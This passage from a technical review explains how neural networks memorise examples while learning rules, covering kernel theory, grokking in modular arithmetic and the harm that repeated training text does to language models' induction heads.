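The shared part is the prediction made through μ₁. The term μ⋆²wᵢ is the correction the model has stored for this example, and λwᵢ is the error that remains. Learning the rule depends only on the size of μ⋆² + λ relative to μ₁², because both terms limit how much the shared part adjusts to fit individual labels. Recall depends on how the sum is divided between μ⋆² and λ, because stronger regularisation leaves more of each correction out of the model.

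Farné and colleagues derive the regularisation that gives the lowest rule error. Unless μ⋆² is already too large, it satisfies

(λ + μ⋆²) / μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

For ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.94, so the ideal kernel has μ⋆² ≈ 0.94μ₁². It needs no regularisation, so the model recalls every fact and has the lowest rule error possible with this loss. The researchers describe this kernel by the angle arctan(μ₁/μ⋆), which is 0.8011 radians. The ideal angle depends on the proportion of facts but not on the number of examples. If half the examples are facts, μ⋆² should be about 5.3 times μ₁².

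Solving their equations for the squared-error loss gives the errors below for the main example.

| Model | μ⋆²/μ₁² | Rule error as λ → 0 | Fact error as λ → 0 | Lowest rule error | Fact error at that λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0 | 0.229 | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.244 |
| erf kernel | 0.09 | 0.221 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| ReLU kernel | 0.36 | 0.212 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.013 |
| Ideal kernel | 0.94 | 0.208 | 0 | 0.208 | 0 |

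The linear model has to use the same weights for the rule and the facts. It gets nearly 20 per cent of the facts wrong even as λ → 0, and more with stronger regularisation. All three kernels can recall every fact, but they differ in how much this raises their rule error. For the ReLU kernel, the increase is less than half a percentage point, and at its lowest rule error it still recalls almost 99 per cent of the facts. The erf kernel has less capacity for storing individual examples, so it needs more regularisation to learn the rule well, and it then fails to recall a sixth of the facts. A kernel with a higher μ⋆² than the ideal one would recall every fact but learn the rule less well, because μ⋆² would act as excessive regularisation that no choice of λ could undo.

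The hinge loss, which ignores examples the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, gives slightly different results. The lowest rule errors are 0.2094 for the linear model, 0.2068 for the erf kernel and 0.2031 for the ReLU kernel. The linear model can now recall all the facts, but no strength of regularisation makes both its errors low. No kernel reaches the lowest rule error and perfect recall at exactly the same setting, though some come close.

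As the number of examples grows, the rule error of every kernel trained with the squared-error loss falls in proportion to 1/√α, while the best possible error falls in proportion to 1/α. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. Storing the facts does not cause the slower rate, since the rate is the same when strong regularisation sacrifices recall. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can learn the rule at the faster rate and also remember the facts.

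### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

Farné and colleagues built a similar task from CIFAR-10 photographs. Every cat is labelled +1 and every dog −1, while each car has a random label. Cars make up a fifth of the training set. They measure the rule error on new pictures of cats and dogs, and the fact error on the training cars.

They first used a kernel in which the similarity between two images falls with the distance between them, at a rate set by a parameter η. The theory predicts that η should be higher for a model that has to fit every label than for one with tuned regularisation. With about 12,300 training images, the best values were about 6.75 and 4.0 respectively, in the predicted order. The numerical theory did not carry over to the photographs, where two kernels with identical μ₁ and μ⋆ had different errors. In theory they should perform identically, and on random inputs they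 nearly did.

The researchers then tested whether learned features reduce the conflict. They trained convolutional networks of about 2.74 million parameters without regularisation on 6,144 images, including 1,228 of cars. They then replaced each network's output layer with a new linear one, which they fitted at many strengths of regularisation while keeping the other layers frozen. They did the same with an untrained two-layer network with random weights for comparison.

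With random features, the output layer that was most accurate on cats and dogs misclassified a substantial fraction of the cars. Training the two-layer network improved both scores but did not remove the conflict between them. In a trained four-layer network, the output layer with the lowest test error still classified all 1,228 cars correctly. One linear layer could therefore use the network's final features both to tell cats from dogs and to recover each car's arbitrary label.

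This task is easier than the theoretical one in one important respect, because a network can tell cars from animals and so can confine its exceptions to a region of the input space where the rule never applies. The theoretical model draws rules and facts from the same distribution. The random-feature network had the same advantage and still showed a conflict, so training must have contributed something. The experiment does not show what training contributed, or that depth was responsible.

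### Consequences for interpretation

A network can both represent a rule and memorise examples, so evidence of one does not rule out the other. A network with many spare directions, unlike the toy network, can store corrections for individual examples alongside the rule. Some researchers use this idea to separate memorised directions from shared ones in trained weights.

The corrections may also be easy to miss. In the example with 10,000 weak coordinates, the directions that hold the noise have little variance, so a researcher who kept only the strongest directions in the data would see the rule and discard the evidence of memorisation. That evidence would also be hard to find in the weights, because the hundred corrections are added together and can't be separated without the training inputs.

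It is uncertain how well this picture describes deep networks, because the theory assumes fixed features. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, distinguish "lazy" training from feature training. In lazy training, a very wide network behaves like a kernel model whose kernel hardly changes. In feature training, the kernel changes as the network learns how best to represent the data. Most exact results, including Rocks and Mehta's, concern lazy training. Bartlett and colleagues warn that their theorem does not directly apply even to lazy training, because it requires the input's components to be independent.

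The hidden layer of a fixed-kernel model never changes, so the model cannot develop a feature for cats or a direction for one particular car, and all the storage has to be in the output weights. The quantities μ₁ and μ⋆ describe how much capacity the model's features provide for each task, and the researcher fixes both by choosing the kernel. The theory therefore cannot predict which features training will create, whether a stored example will get its own direction, or which layer will hold it.

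An experiment by Feldman and Zhang suggests that trained networks store their exceptions in the layers before the output layer. They trained an image network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the output layer, and retrained only that layer on thousands of random subsets. If the output layer did the memorising, leaving an image out of the retraining should have made its label hard to predict. The memorisation score, which measures how much leaving an image out lowers accuracy on that image, was above 0.25 for only 38 training images, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network on each subset. The earlier layers had already placed the unusual images close to others of the same class, so a new output layer could classify them correctly without having trained on them.

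## How does a general solution replace a memorised one during training?

When a small network learns arithmetic from examples, it often memorises them first. It then gradually develops a general solution while still answering new problems poorly, and its test accuracy rises only when that solution affects its outputs more than the memorised answers do. Researchers call this late generalisation "grokking". It is the best-understood case of a network replacing a memorised solution with a general one.

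### Arithmetic tables with missing entries

Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, so 90 + 10 = 3 modulo 97. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of such sums, products or quotients and tested them on the missing entries. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from the table how the numbers relate to each other.

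A network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 reached almost perfect training accuracy in fewer than 1,000 updates. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved during the first 100,000 updates and took close to a million to reach the same level. The loss on the other half rose for most of that time before it fell, so this is also double descent over training time.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. Another task was to compose rearrangements of five objects. When the networks trained on about 25 to 30 per cent of the table for this task, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, but hardly changed the time to fit the training examples. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose more closely together. On some tasks, the networks never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised,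 even with 95 per cent of the table.

With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data as it did with most other changes to training. But the million-update run used no weight decay, which matters for the explanations below.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network has learned after grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the angles and reads off the answer.

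Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is called a frequency. The network's first layer converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Its middle layers combine them using two school identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

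The score is highest when c equals a + b, up to a multiple of 113.

Addition modulo 5 with k = 1 makes a smaller example. Each step around the circle is then 72 degrees. To add 3 and 4, start with the angles 216° and 288°, whose cosines are −0.81 and 0.31 and whose sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum, which is the angle 144°, or two steps. The scores are:

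| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score belongs to 2, which is the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

With only one frequency, modulo 113, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, which leaves very little margin for error. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so the wrong answers' scores mostly cancel out when added together. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

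Nanda and colleagues tested this interpretation by removing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much higher. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the other parts were slightly harmful. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores also accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and few other interpretations of a trained network are as complete.

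### A circuit that test accuracy does not reveal

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, which track how far a mechanism has developed.

Restricted loss is calculated after removing everything from the outputs except the five key frequencies and a constant, so it measures how well the general circuit would perform without the rest of the network. Excluded loss is calculated on the training examples after removing the key frequencies. Memorised answers are spread across many frequencies, so this removal barely raises the loss of a network that relies on them, but greatly raises the loss of one that relies on the rotation circuit.

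The two measures divide the main run into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which in this run is a single update.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

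During circuit formation, training loss and test loss are both flat, but excluded loss rises. This rise shows that the network is using the rotation circuit instead of memorised answers for more and more of its training examples. The weights shrink during this phase, and shrink faster during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised solution.

Test accuracy does not show any of this because it depends only on which answer has the highest score. Suppose that, on an unseen sum, the stored answers add 5 to the score of a wrong answer. The network is wrong whether the circuit adds 1 or 4.9 to the score of the correct answer. It gets the sum right only once the circuit's contribution exceeds that of the stored answers, either because the circuit's contribution grows or because the stored one shrinks. When many unseen sums reach that point at about the same time, smooth growth in the circuit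 produces a sudden rise in accuracy.

At epoch 9,000 the network failed on new sums, much as it had at epoch 1,000, even though by then it contained a general method for adding. Poor test accuracy therefore does not show that a network has only memorised.

Researchers can calculate these measures only after they have understood the finished network. Different training runs settle on different frequencies, so someone looking at epoch 5,000 would not know which ones to keep. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that progress measures usually depend on hindsight in this way, and that researchers have demonstrated them most completely for grokking. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when accuracy would rise, and their analysis took a lot of manual work for one small network and one task.

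### Why training would abandon a solution that works

By epoch 1,400 the network already had the training examples right, so it is not obvious why it should change. Varma and colleagues explain the change by the size of the weights needed to give confident answers. Once every training answer is correct, the network can still reduce its loss by raising the correct answer's score further above the others. Larger scores usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights.

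Suppose the memorised solution needs squared weights that sum to 400 to give correct answers a certain lead over wrong ones, and the general solution needs squared weights that sum to 100 for the same lead. Replacing the memorised solution with the general one leaves the predictions on the training set unchanged and cuts the penalty on squared weights by three quarters. Gradient descent can make this change gradually, by strengthening the general circuit while weakening the memorised one.

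This account requires the general circuit to be both more efficient and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues used a simulation to check that these conditions are sufficient. In it, gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training examples. When the fully correct table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation showed grokking. When it was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when the two were equally quick to learn, generalisation was not delayed.

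They also tested the claim behind the critical dataset size, that only memorising needs larger weights as the dataset grows. They trained some networks on random labels to isolate memorisation. To isolate the general circuit, they trained others on large datasets and kept those whose scores came almost entirely from the trigonometric method. They then compared the weights each kind of network needed for the same score, and the results confirmed the claim.

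If efficiency decides which solution survives, grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues confirmed this prediction by taking successful networks and training them on fewer examples. Test accuracy collapsed, an effect they call ungrokking. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed examples. The collapse was abrupt, as the theory also predicted, and the result held on several other tasks.

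A further experiment used datasets near the critical size, where neither solution has a clear advantage. At least six of 200 runs ended with middling test accuracy, 83 per cent in one case. This is weaker evidence because the theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

The main gap in the account is that Power and colleagues observed grokking without weight decay, although Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other regularisation. Varma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that gradient descent itself favours efficient solutions, though less strongly than weight decay does. This would explain why grokking without weight decay is slower and harder to produce.

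### From fixed features to learned ones

The main rival account does not depend on weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues argue that a network first fits its training data using its initial features, as a kernel model does, and only later learns better ones. On this account, what looks like memorisation is the best fit available with unsuitable features.

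One demonstration uses a two-layer network that learns the square of one hidden combination of D input numbers. The network's initial features represent linear functions well and quadratic ones poorly. If those features stay fixed, the network needs a number of examples proportional to D² to learn the target, but if they adapt, it needs a number proportional only to D. Between these amounts, a network that fits the data with its initial features predicts poorly, although the data are sufficient to learn a better solution. If the features change slowly, the network fits the training examples first and generalises only later, which is called grokking.

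Kumar and colleagues controlled the speed of feature learning by multiplying the network's output by a constant, α. When α is large, a tiny adjustment to the weights changes the output enough to fit the training data, so the features barely change. Larger values of α lengthened the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, while small values removed it. Changing α also made grokking disappear in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

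In some of their experiments, including one on modular arithmetic, the network grokked without weight decay while its weights grew, so a shift to smaller weights cannot explain the grokking there. The efficiency account could still hold where weight decay is present, since ungrokking is hard to explain without some competition between solutions. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as still unclear.

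Feature learning is not necessary for grokking either. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from a measure of similarity between inputs. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that it can occur in overparameterised linear regression with weight decay, where there are no features to learn.

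Even in a linear model, generalisation can lag behind fitting the training data. Random starting weights in directions that the training examples do not cover have no effect on the training loss but add error to predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay shrinks these weights, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each update, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, they take about 10,000 updates to shrink to 37 per cent of their original size, and the model may have fitted its training data long before then.

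Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, connect weight decay and feature learning in one mechanism. Even when every training answer is correct, weight decay keeps the outputs slightly short of their targets. In a network with one hidden layer, the fraction of a pattern that remains unfitted is approximately

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the strength of weight decay, suitably scaled, and Λ measures how strongly the current features represent the pattern. With λ = 0.01, a well-represented pattern with Λ = 1 keeps an error of 2 per cent, and a poorly represented one with Λ = 0.01 keeps 67 per cent. The leftover error continues to produce updates that strengthen the weak patterns. For modular addition, these include the waves that make up the rotation circuit.

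The theory predicts that the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), and that weight decay above a certain strength prevents generalisation. Both predictions held across a grid of 7,560 networks trained with different learning rates and strengths of weight decay. The timing alone does not establish the mechanism, though, because linear models with fixed features have the same kind of delay, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge. They also observed the relevant waves becoming stronger in the network after it had fitted its training set, which is better evidence for feature learning.

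Grokking probably has no single cause. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) separates three events: fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy. The gaps between these events can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar. In the paper's simple model, test accuracy can remain low even when the useful feature has nearly its correct strength, because the network still gives weight to irrelevant inputs. The same problem keeps test accuracy low during circuit formation.

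### A race between two solutions

These accounts explain the delay but not how large a network has to be before it memorises first. Song and Ye tested whether that size depends on which solution the network learns faster. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo p, where p is prime.

They measured the generalisation time, T_gen, as the number of epochs a network needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the missing entries. To measure memorisation separately, they trained the same kind of network on random labels with the same information content. The memorisation time, T_mem, is the number of epochs this network needed to get 99 per cent of those labels right.

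For a given prime, the outcome depended on the size of the network. The smallest networks learned neither the training examples nor the rule within the time allowed. Somewhat larger networks generalised at once, because the time they needed to generalise (T_gen) was shorter than the time they needed to memorise (T_mem). Even larger networks could memorise faster than they could generalise, so they memorised first and grokked later.

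Memorisation time depended almost entirely on the share of the network's capacity, f, that the random labels would fill:

T_mem ≈ 12.07 · exp(11.11f)

Song and Ye estimated capacity with the bits-per-parameter method of Morris and colleagues. The formula gives a memorisation time (T_mem) of about 37 epochs when the labels need a tenth of the capacity (f = 0.1) and about 3,100 when they need half (f = 0.5). Doubling the number of parameters halves f, which reduces T_mem about sixteenfold from its value at f = 0.5, to roughly 190 epochs. The same doubling cuts generalisation time by only slightly more than half, so memorisation becomes faster than generalisation as networks grow.

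The difference between the time needed to memorise and the time needed to generalise helps explain why networks with ample capacity often generalise at once. For p = 113, storing the training labels takes about 43,000 bits, which is within the estimated capacity of a network with 55,000 parameters. Song and Ye's fitted curves for the two times cross only at about 240,000 parameters. Across primes, consistent grokking began in networks typically a third smaller than the crossing point, but still well above the size needed for storage.

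The fitted curves also predict an upper limit on the network sizes at which memorisation finishes before generalisation. Very large networks memorise in a few epochs and cannot become much faster, while their generalisation time continues to fall. Larger primes have bigger tables that take longer to memorise, so this range of sizes narrows. Song and Ye refitted the curves on ten primes between 97 and 139 and predicted that the range vanishes at a prime near 168, with a 95 per cent interval from 149 to 193. Above that prime, no network of any size should grok in all ten runs with different starting weights.

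The prediction was roughly right. At 193, 197 and 199, no size tested grokked in every run, but five exceptions occurred at 173, 181 and 191. The result also fits the earlier observation by Power and colleagues that enough data removes the delay. It is less useful as a formula, because the constants need refitting for each training setup and the tests with deeper networks were inconclusive. The measured generalisation time may also include some memorising time, so the two processes are not completely separate.

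### Does this happen outside arithmetic?

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking in tasks with images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Because they produced the delay deliberately, their results show that the mechanism can operate outside arithmetic but give little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary training.

The change is probably less abrupt in language models. Kumar and colleagues point out that grokking is impossible with unlimited fresh data, and many language models come close to that condition because they see most of their training text only about once. Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking requires a clear gap between an inefficient solution that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly. They do not expect one sharp transition in a language model, because it learns spelling, grammar, facts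 and much else with many circuits that differ in learning speed and efficiency.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for smaller, separate transitions. They used ten versions of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model, saved at different stages of its training. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Li and colleagues grouped training passages by when the model's loss on them became low and stable, and matched them with similar test questions on mathematics, code, common sense and science.

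The model became reliably correct on different groups of questions at different times rather than all at once, usually some time after the loss on similar training passages had levelled off. The model's choice of experts kept changing during these delays. Similar passages came to use more similar sequences of experts, and two measures of this change correlated with test accuracy at above 0.92 in absolute value in all four subjects. Training loss was a much less consistent guide to test accuracy.

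This agrees with the arithmetic result that a network can reorganise itself while its training loss is flat, but it is weak evidence that memorisation came first. A passage can have a low loss because the model predicts it from general knowledge, and Li and colleagues concede that this applies to passages the model has not yet seen. Grouping test questions by when the model becomes reliably correct also makes each group's accuracy jump at that point. With at most ten versions of the model, almost any quantity that changed steadily would correlate strongly with improving accuracy.

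*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) raises two further objections to Li and colleagues' work. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each version of the model before testing it, so the improvement may not come from the original training alone. They also had no held-out set comparable to the training examples.

Muckatira and colleagues made such a comparison for grammar. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 updates on web text, then tested whether the models gave a higher probability to "Raymond is selling this sketch" than to "Raymond is selling this sketches". For each pair, they checked whether the phrase that makes the sentence correct or incorrect, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches", had appeared word for word in the training text.

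The 60-million-parameter model usually reached 80 per cent accuracy 100 to 900 updates earlier on pairs with a phrase from the training text than on the other pairs. This delay appeared for five kinds of grammatical rule but not for a sixth, and random divisions of the same pairs did not reproduce it. The researchers excluded 46 of the 67 available test sets because the models learned them too early or never learned them well, so the result does not show how common such delays are.

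The delay is also much shorter than the thousandfold gap in modular division, and it may not involve memorisation. Phrases that occur in the training text tend to contain more common words, which a model learns sooner. Dividing the pairs at random does not control for this. Some of the phrases may have appeared only after the model had learned to judge them correctly, because the researchers counted appearances at any point in the 2,000 updates. They also point out that the model had probably been trained on other phrases that follow the same rule.

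Their measurements of activations provide the closest parallel to the hidden arithmetic circuit. They averaged the difference between the model's activations for correct and incorrect sentences, using only pairs with phrases from the training text. For irregular verbs, such as "went" and "gone", the resulting direction already distinguished correct from incorrect sentences early in training, even in pairs without such phrases. Accuracy took 500 to 600 more updates to reach 80 per cent on these pairs than on the pairs with familiar phrases. But other rules did not show this early separation, and the researchers did not remove the direction to check whether the model used it.

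## What does repeated text do to a language model's general circuits?

Repeating a small part of the training text many times can make a language model noticeably worse at predicting new text. It harms the model's ability to copy from earlier in the same text even more, and it weakens induction heads, the circuits thought to do much of that copying. The cause is still uncertain. The usual explanation is that memorised text uses capacity that these circuits need, but estimates of model capacity suggest that the models had plenty left.

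### Far more text than a model can store

Morris and colleagues give the example of a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At their estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, this model can store about 29 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), an average of about 0.002 bits per training token.

A language model typically needs around 3 bits to encode a token of unfamiliar text, so the 8-billion-parameter model could memorise at most about 10 billion tokens in full, less than 0.1 per cent of its training text. Such a model is therefore in the underfitting regime for most of its training text. The capacity estimate comes from much smaller models, but the conclusion would hold even if the true capacity were ten times higher.

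*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work linking memorisation to how many times a passage appears in the training data. Removing duplicates makes models reproduce their training text less often. A model can therefore overfit a few duplicated passages while it underfits everything else, which an average would not show.

### How many repeats are harmless?

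Developers also repeat text deliberately. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), most early large language models trained for a single epoch, and researchers warned against reusing text. Good human-written text has since become scarce, and the question now is how best to reuse it. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes training for several epochs as common, particularly with extra repeats of high-quality sources. Microsoft reported gains from training its Phi-4 model for up to 12 epochs on synthetic text.

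Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and calculated how much fresh text would have produced the same improvement as the repeated text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

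They also compared each repeated run with a run on the same total amount of fresh text. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was approximately

0.02 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)N/U

Here R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. Training for four epochs with five unique tokens per parameter gives z = 0.6 and adds only about 0.01 to the loss. This agrees with an earlier finding that repeating text for up to four epochs is nearly as good as using fresh text.

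The formula also helps explain why studies disagree about large models. When the amount of unique text was fixed at one billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique web text grew in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near four at every size.

Other recent experiments also found a limit to how much repetition helps. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model of 520 million parameters did better with eight repeats of its target text than with four or sixteen. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), models trained on only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text reached their lowest loss on new text, roughly 4.9, after about five epochs. By epoch 32, that loss had risen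 above 7.6.

The arrangement of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, the loss on new text rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Yet the gap between the loss on new text and on training text almost disappeared, so a small gap is poor evidence that a model has generalised well. Weight decay reduces the harm from repetition, and their models were trained without it, so the exact limits may differ for other training methods.

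### A small subset repeated many times

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a small part of the training data is repeated many times, rather than all of it a few times, and looked for the effects inside the models.

The researchers trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90 per cent of the tokens were unique and 10 per cent came from a repeated subset. The subset could be 1 per cent of the training tokens repeated 10 times, 0.1 per cent repeated 100 times or 0.01 per cent repeated 1,000 times, so the number of repeats varied while the total amount of repeated text stayed the same. In further runs, the repeated share ranged from 1 to 90 per cent. The researchers tested the models on separate text and compared them with control models trained only on unique text.

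The damage was greatest at intermediate rates of repetition. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was repeating 0.1 per cent of the data about 100 times, so that the repeats made up a tenth of the training data. The model then performed like one with 400 million parameters, according to the paper's abstract, or had a loss nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model, according to the main text. Either way, its effective size fell by roughly half, a much larger reduction than leaving out that tenth of the data would have caused.

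The harm was greatest when the loss on the repeated text approached zero, which is when the model had memorised it. With 90 per cent repeated text, the loss on new text showed double descent during training: it fell, rose, then fell again. With 50 per cent, the loss stayed on a long plateau instead of rising.

Fewer repeats were enough to damage larger models. According to the researchers' fitted curves, damage to an 800-million-parameter model is at least half its maximum between about 40 and 1,800 repeats. Extrapolating the curves to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters predicts substantial damage from two repeats. But the curves assume 100 billion training tokens for every model, which would be less than one token per parameter for GPT-3, so they do not show that two repeats would harm a large model trained on trillions of tokens.

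Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with training data scaled to the size of the model, again with 10 per cent repeated text. Their models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and the loss again peaked at intermediate repetition. The peak was typically about 3 per cent above the loss without repetition. For the largest model, it occurred at about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. A model trained without repetition could have reached the same loss with two-thirds of the computation. The two-thirds figure is less certain than the peak, because it depends on a curve fitted to six models.

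### How an induction head copies

An attention head is a unit in an attention layer that selects earlier tokens and brings information from them to the current position. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example A B C A B, where the model should predict C because C followed B the first time.

The circuit needs heads in two layers:

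1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of C now carries the information "preceded by B".
2. At the final B, the induction head looks for earlier positions with the record "preceded by B" and finds C. This step is called prefix matching.
3. The induction head copies C to the current position, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

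The same steps work for a character's name in a novel, a variable in a program or a random string. The induction head is a general circuit because these steps depend on the pattern in the current text rather than on any particular training example.

Copying involves other parts of a model besides induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head clearly harmed copying in three of eight small open models, but had a weak or unclear effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the other processing block in the same layer harmed copying about as much or more.

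### Copying suffers more than prediction

Hernandez and colleagues tested copying with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times in a row. They also measured prefix matching on repeated sequences of random tokens by checking how strongly the heads attended to the correct earlier positions. For each score, they worked out what size of control model would have matched it. The table gives the results when 3 per cent of the training tokens came from the repeated subset, at the most harmful rate of repetition.

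| Measure | Factor by which effective model size fell |
| --- | --- |
| Loss on new text | at most 1.15 |
| Prefix matching | 1.47 on average |
| Copying the paragraph | up to 3 |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for prefix matching. Its summary reports an average reduction of 32 per cent in effective size, which matches the factor of 1.47 in a figure caption, but the main text gives a factor of 2. The lower value is safer to use because it appears in two parts of the paper.

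Copying worsened disproportionately at every share of repeated text, but prefix matching did so only when the share was small. The prefix-matching score is more specific to induction heads than copying is. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites evidence that nearly all attention heads contribute to copying, so the threefold loss may include damage to many heads other than induction heads.

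The factors also exaggerate some differences. If a score improves slowly as models grow, a small drop in that score corresponds to a large drop in effective size, so a factor of 3 does not mean that the model copied three times as badly.

But some failures were severe by any measure. When half of the training text was repeated at the most damaging rate, a two-layer model's loss on the paragraph did not fall at all as the model processed more copies. The failure was almost the same with a passage about a tenth as long, so the length of the text was not the cause.

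The paragraph contains the name "Dursley" several times before the invented word "unDursleyish". After "unDurs", a two-layer control model gave "ley" a probability of 68 per cent, while the model trained with repeated text gave it 0.4 per cent. That model did slightly better than the control on a few other names, so individual examples illustrate the damage without showing how large it is overall.

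### Does memorised text use up the room?

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that training favours memorising the repeated text even at the expense of general ability. They estimate a loss of 2.0 per token for a model of 800 million parameters and 2.2 for one of 400 million. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated 10 per cent of its data perfectly, but becomes as poor as the smaller one on everything else. Its average training loss is then

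0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly better than 2.0, so training would favour the exchange. The researchers suspect that the damage peaks when the repeated text is small enough for the model to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses a large part of the model's capacity.

The calculation shows that the exchange would be worthwhile, but not that it is necessary. The later capacity estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter allows a rough check, since it implies that the model can store about 2.9 billion bits. A loss of 2.0 nats is about 2.9 bits per token, so memorising the 100 million tokens of the worst subset takes about 290 million bits. That is only a tenth of the model's capacity, which is hard to reconcile with its effective size falling by half.

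The discrepancy is greater in the newer experiment. The 344-million-parameter model had a loss of about 3.0, so its worst subset contained about 20 million bits, less than 2 per cent of the estimated capacity. Models may store text less efficiently when they see it only about 100 times, but for the repeated text to fill half of each model, capacity would have to fall to about 0.7 bits per parameter in the first experiment and 0.1 in the second.

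Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the most harmful number of repeats hardly depended on the length of training. Repeated text always made up a tenth of the total, so a model trained four times as long was most vulnerable to a subset about four times as large. A fixed capacity implies instead that the most harmful subset should stay the same size for a given model.

They also found a similar peak in linear regression, which has no circuits to displace. Their regression model uses only some of the inputs that determine the target, and the missing inputs shift each target. These shifts tend to cancel out across different examples, but every copy of an example has the same shift, so repetition gives that shift extra weight.

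Repeating examples only a few times gives them little extra influence. If a very small subset recurs many times, the model can fit its quirks by adjusting only a few directions in its weights. The harm is greatest when the repeated examples have a strong influence but are too numerous to fit with so few adjustments. With extremely heavy repetition, the harm peaks when there are about as many repeated examples as weights, which is the interpolation threshold for the repeated subset. Model size still matters, but the harm comes from distorted weights, not from a shortage of storage.

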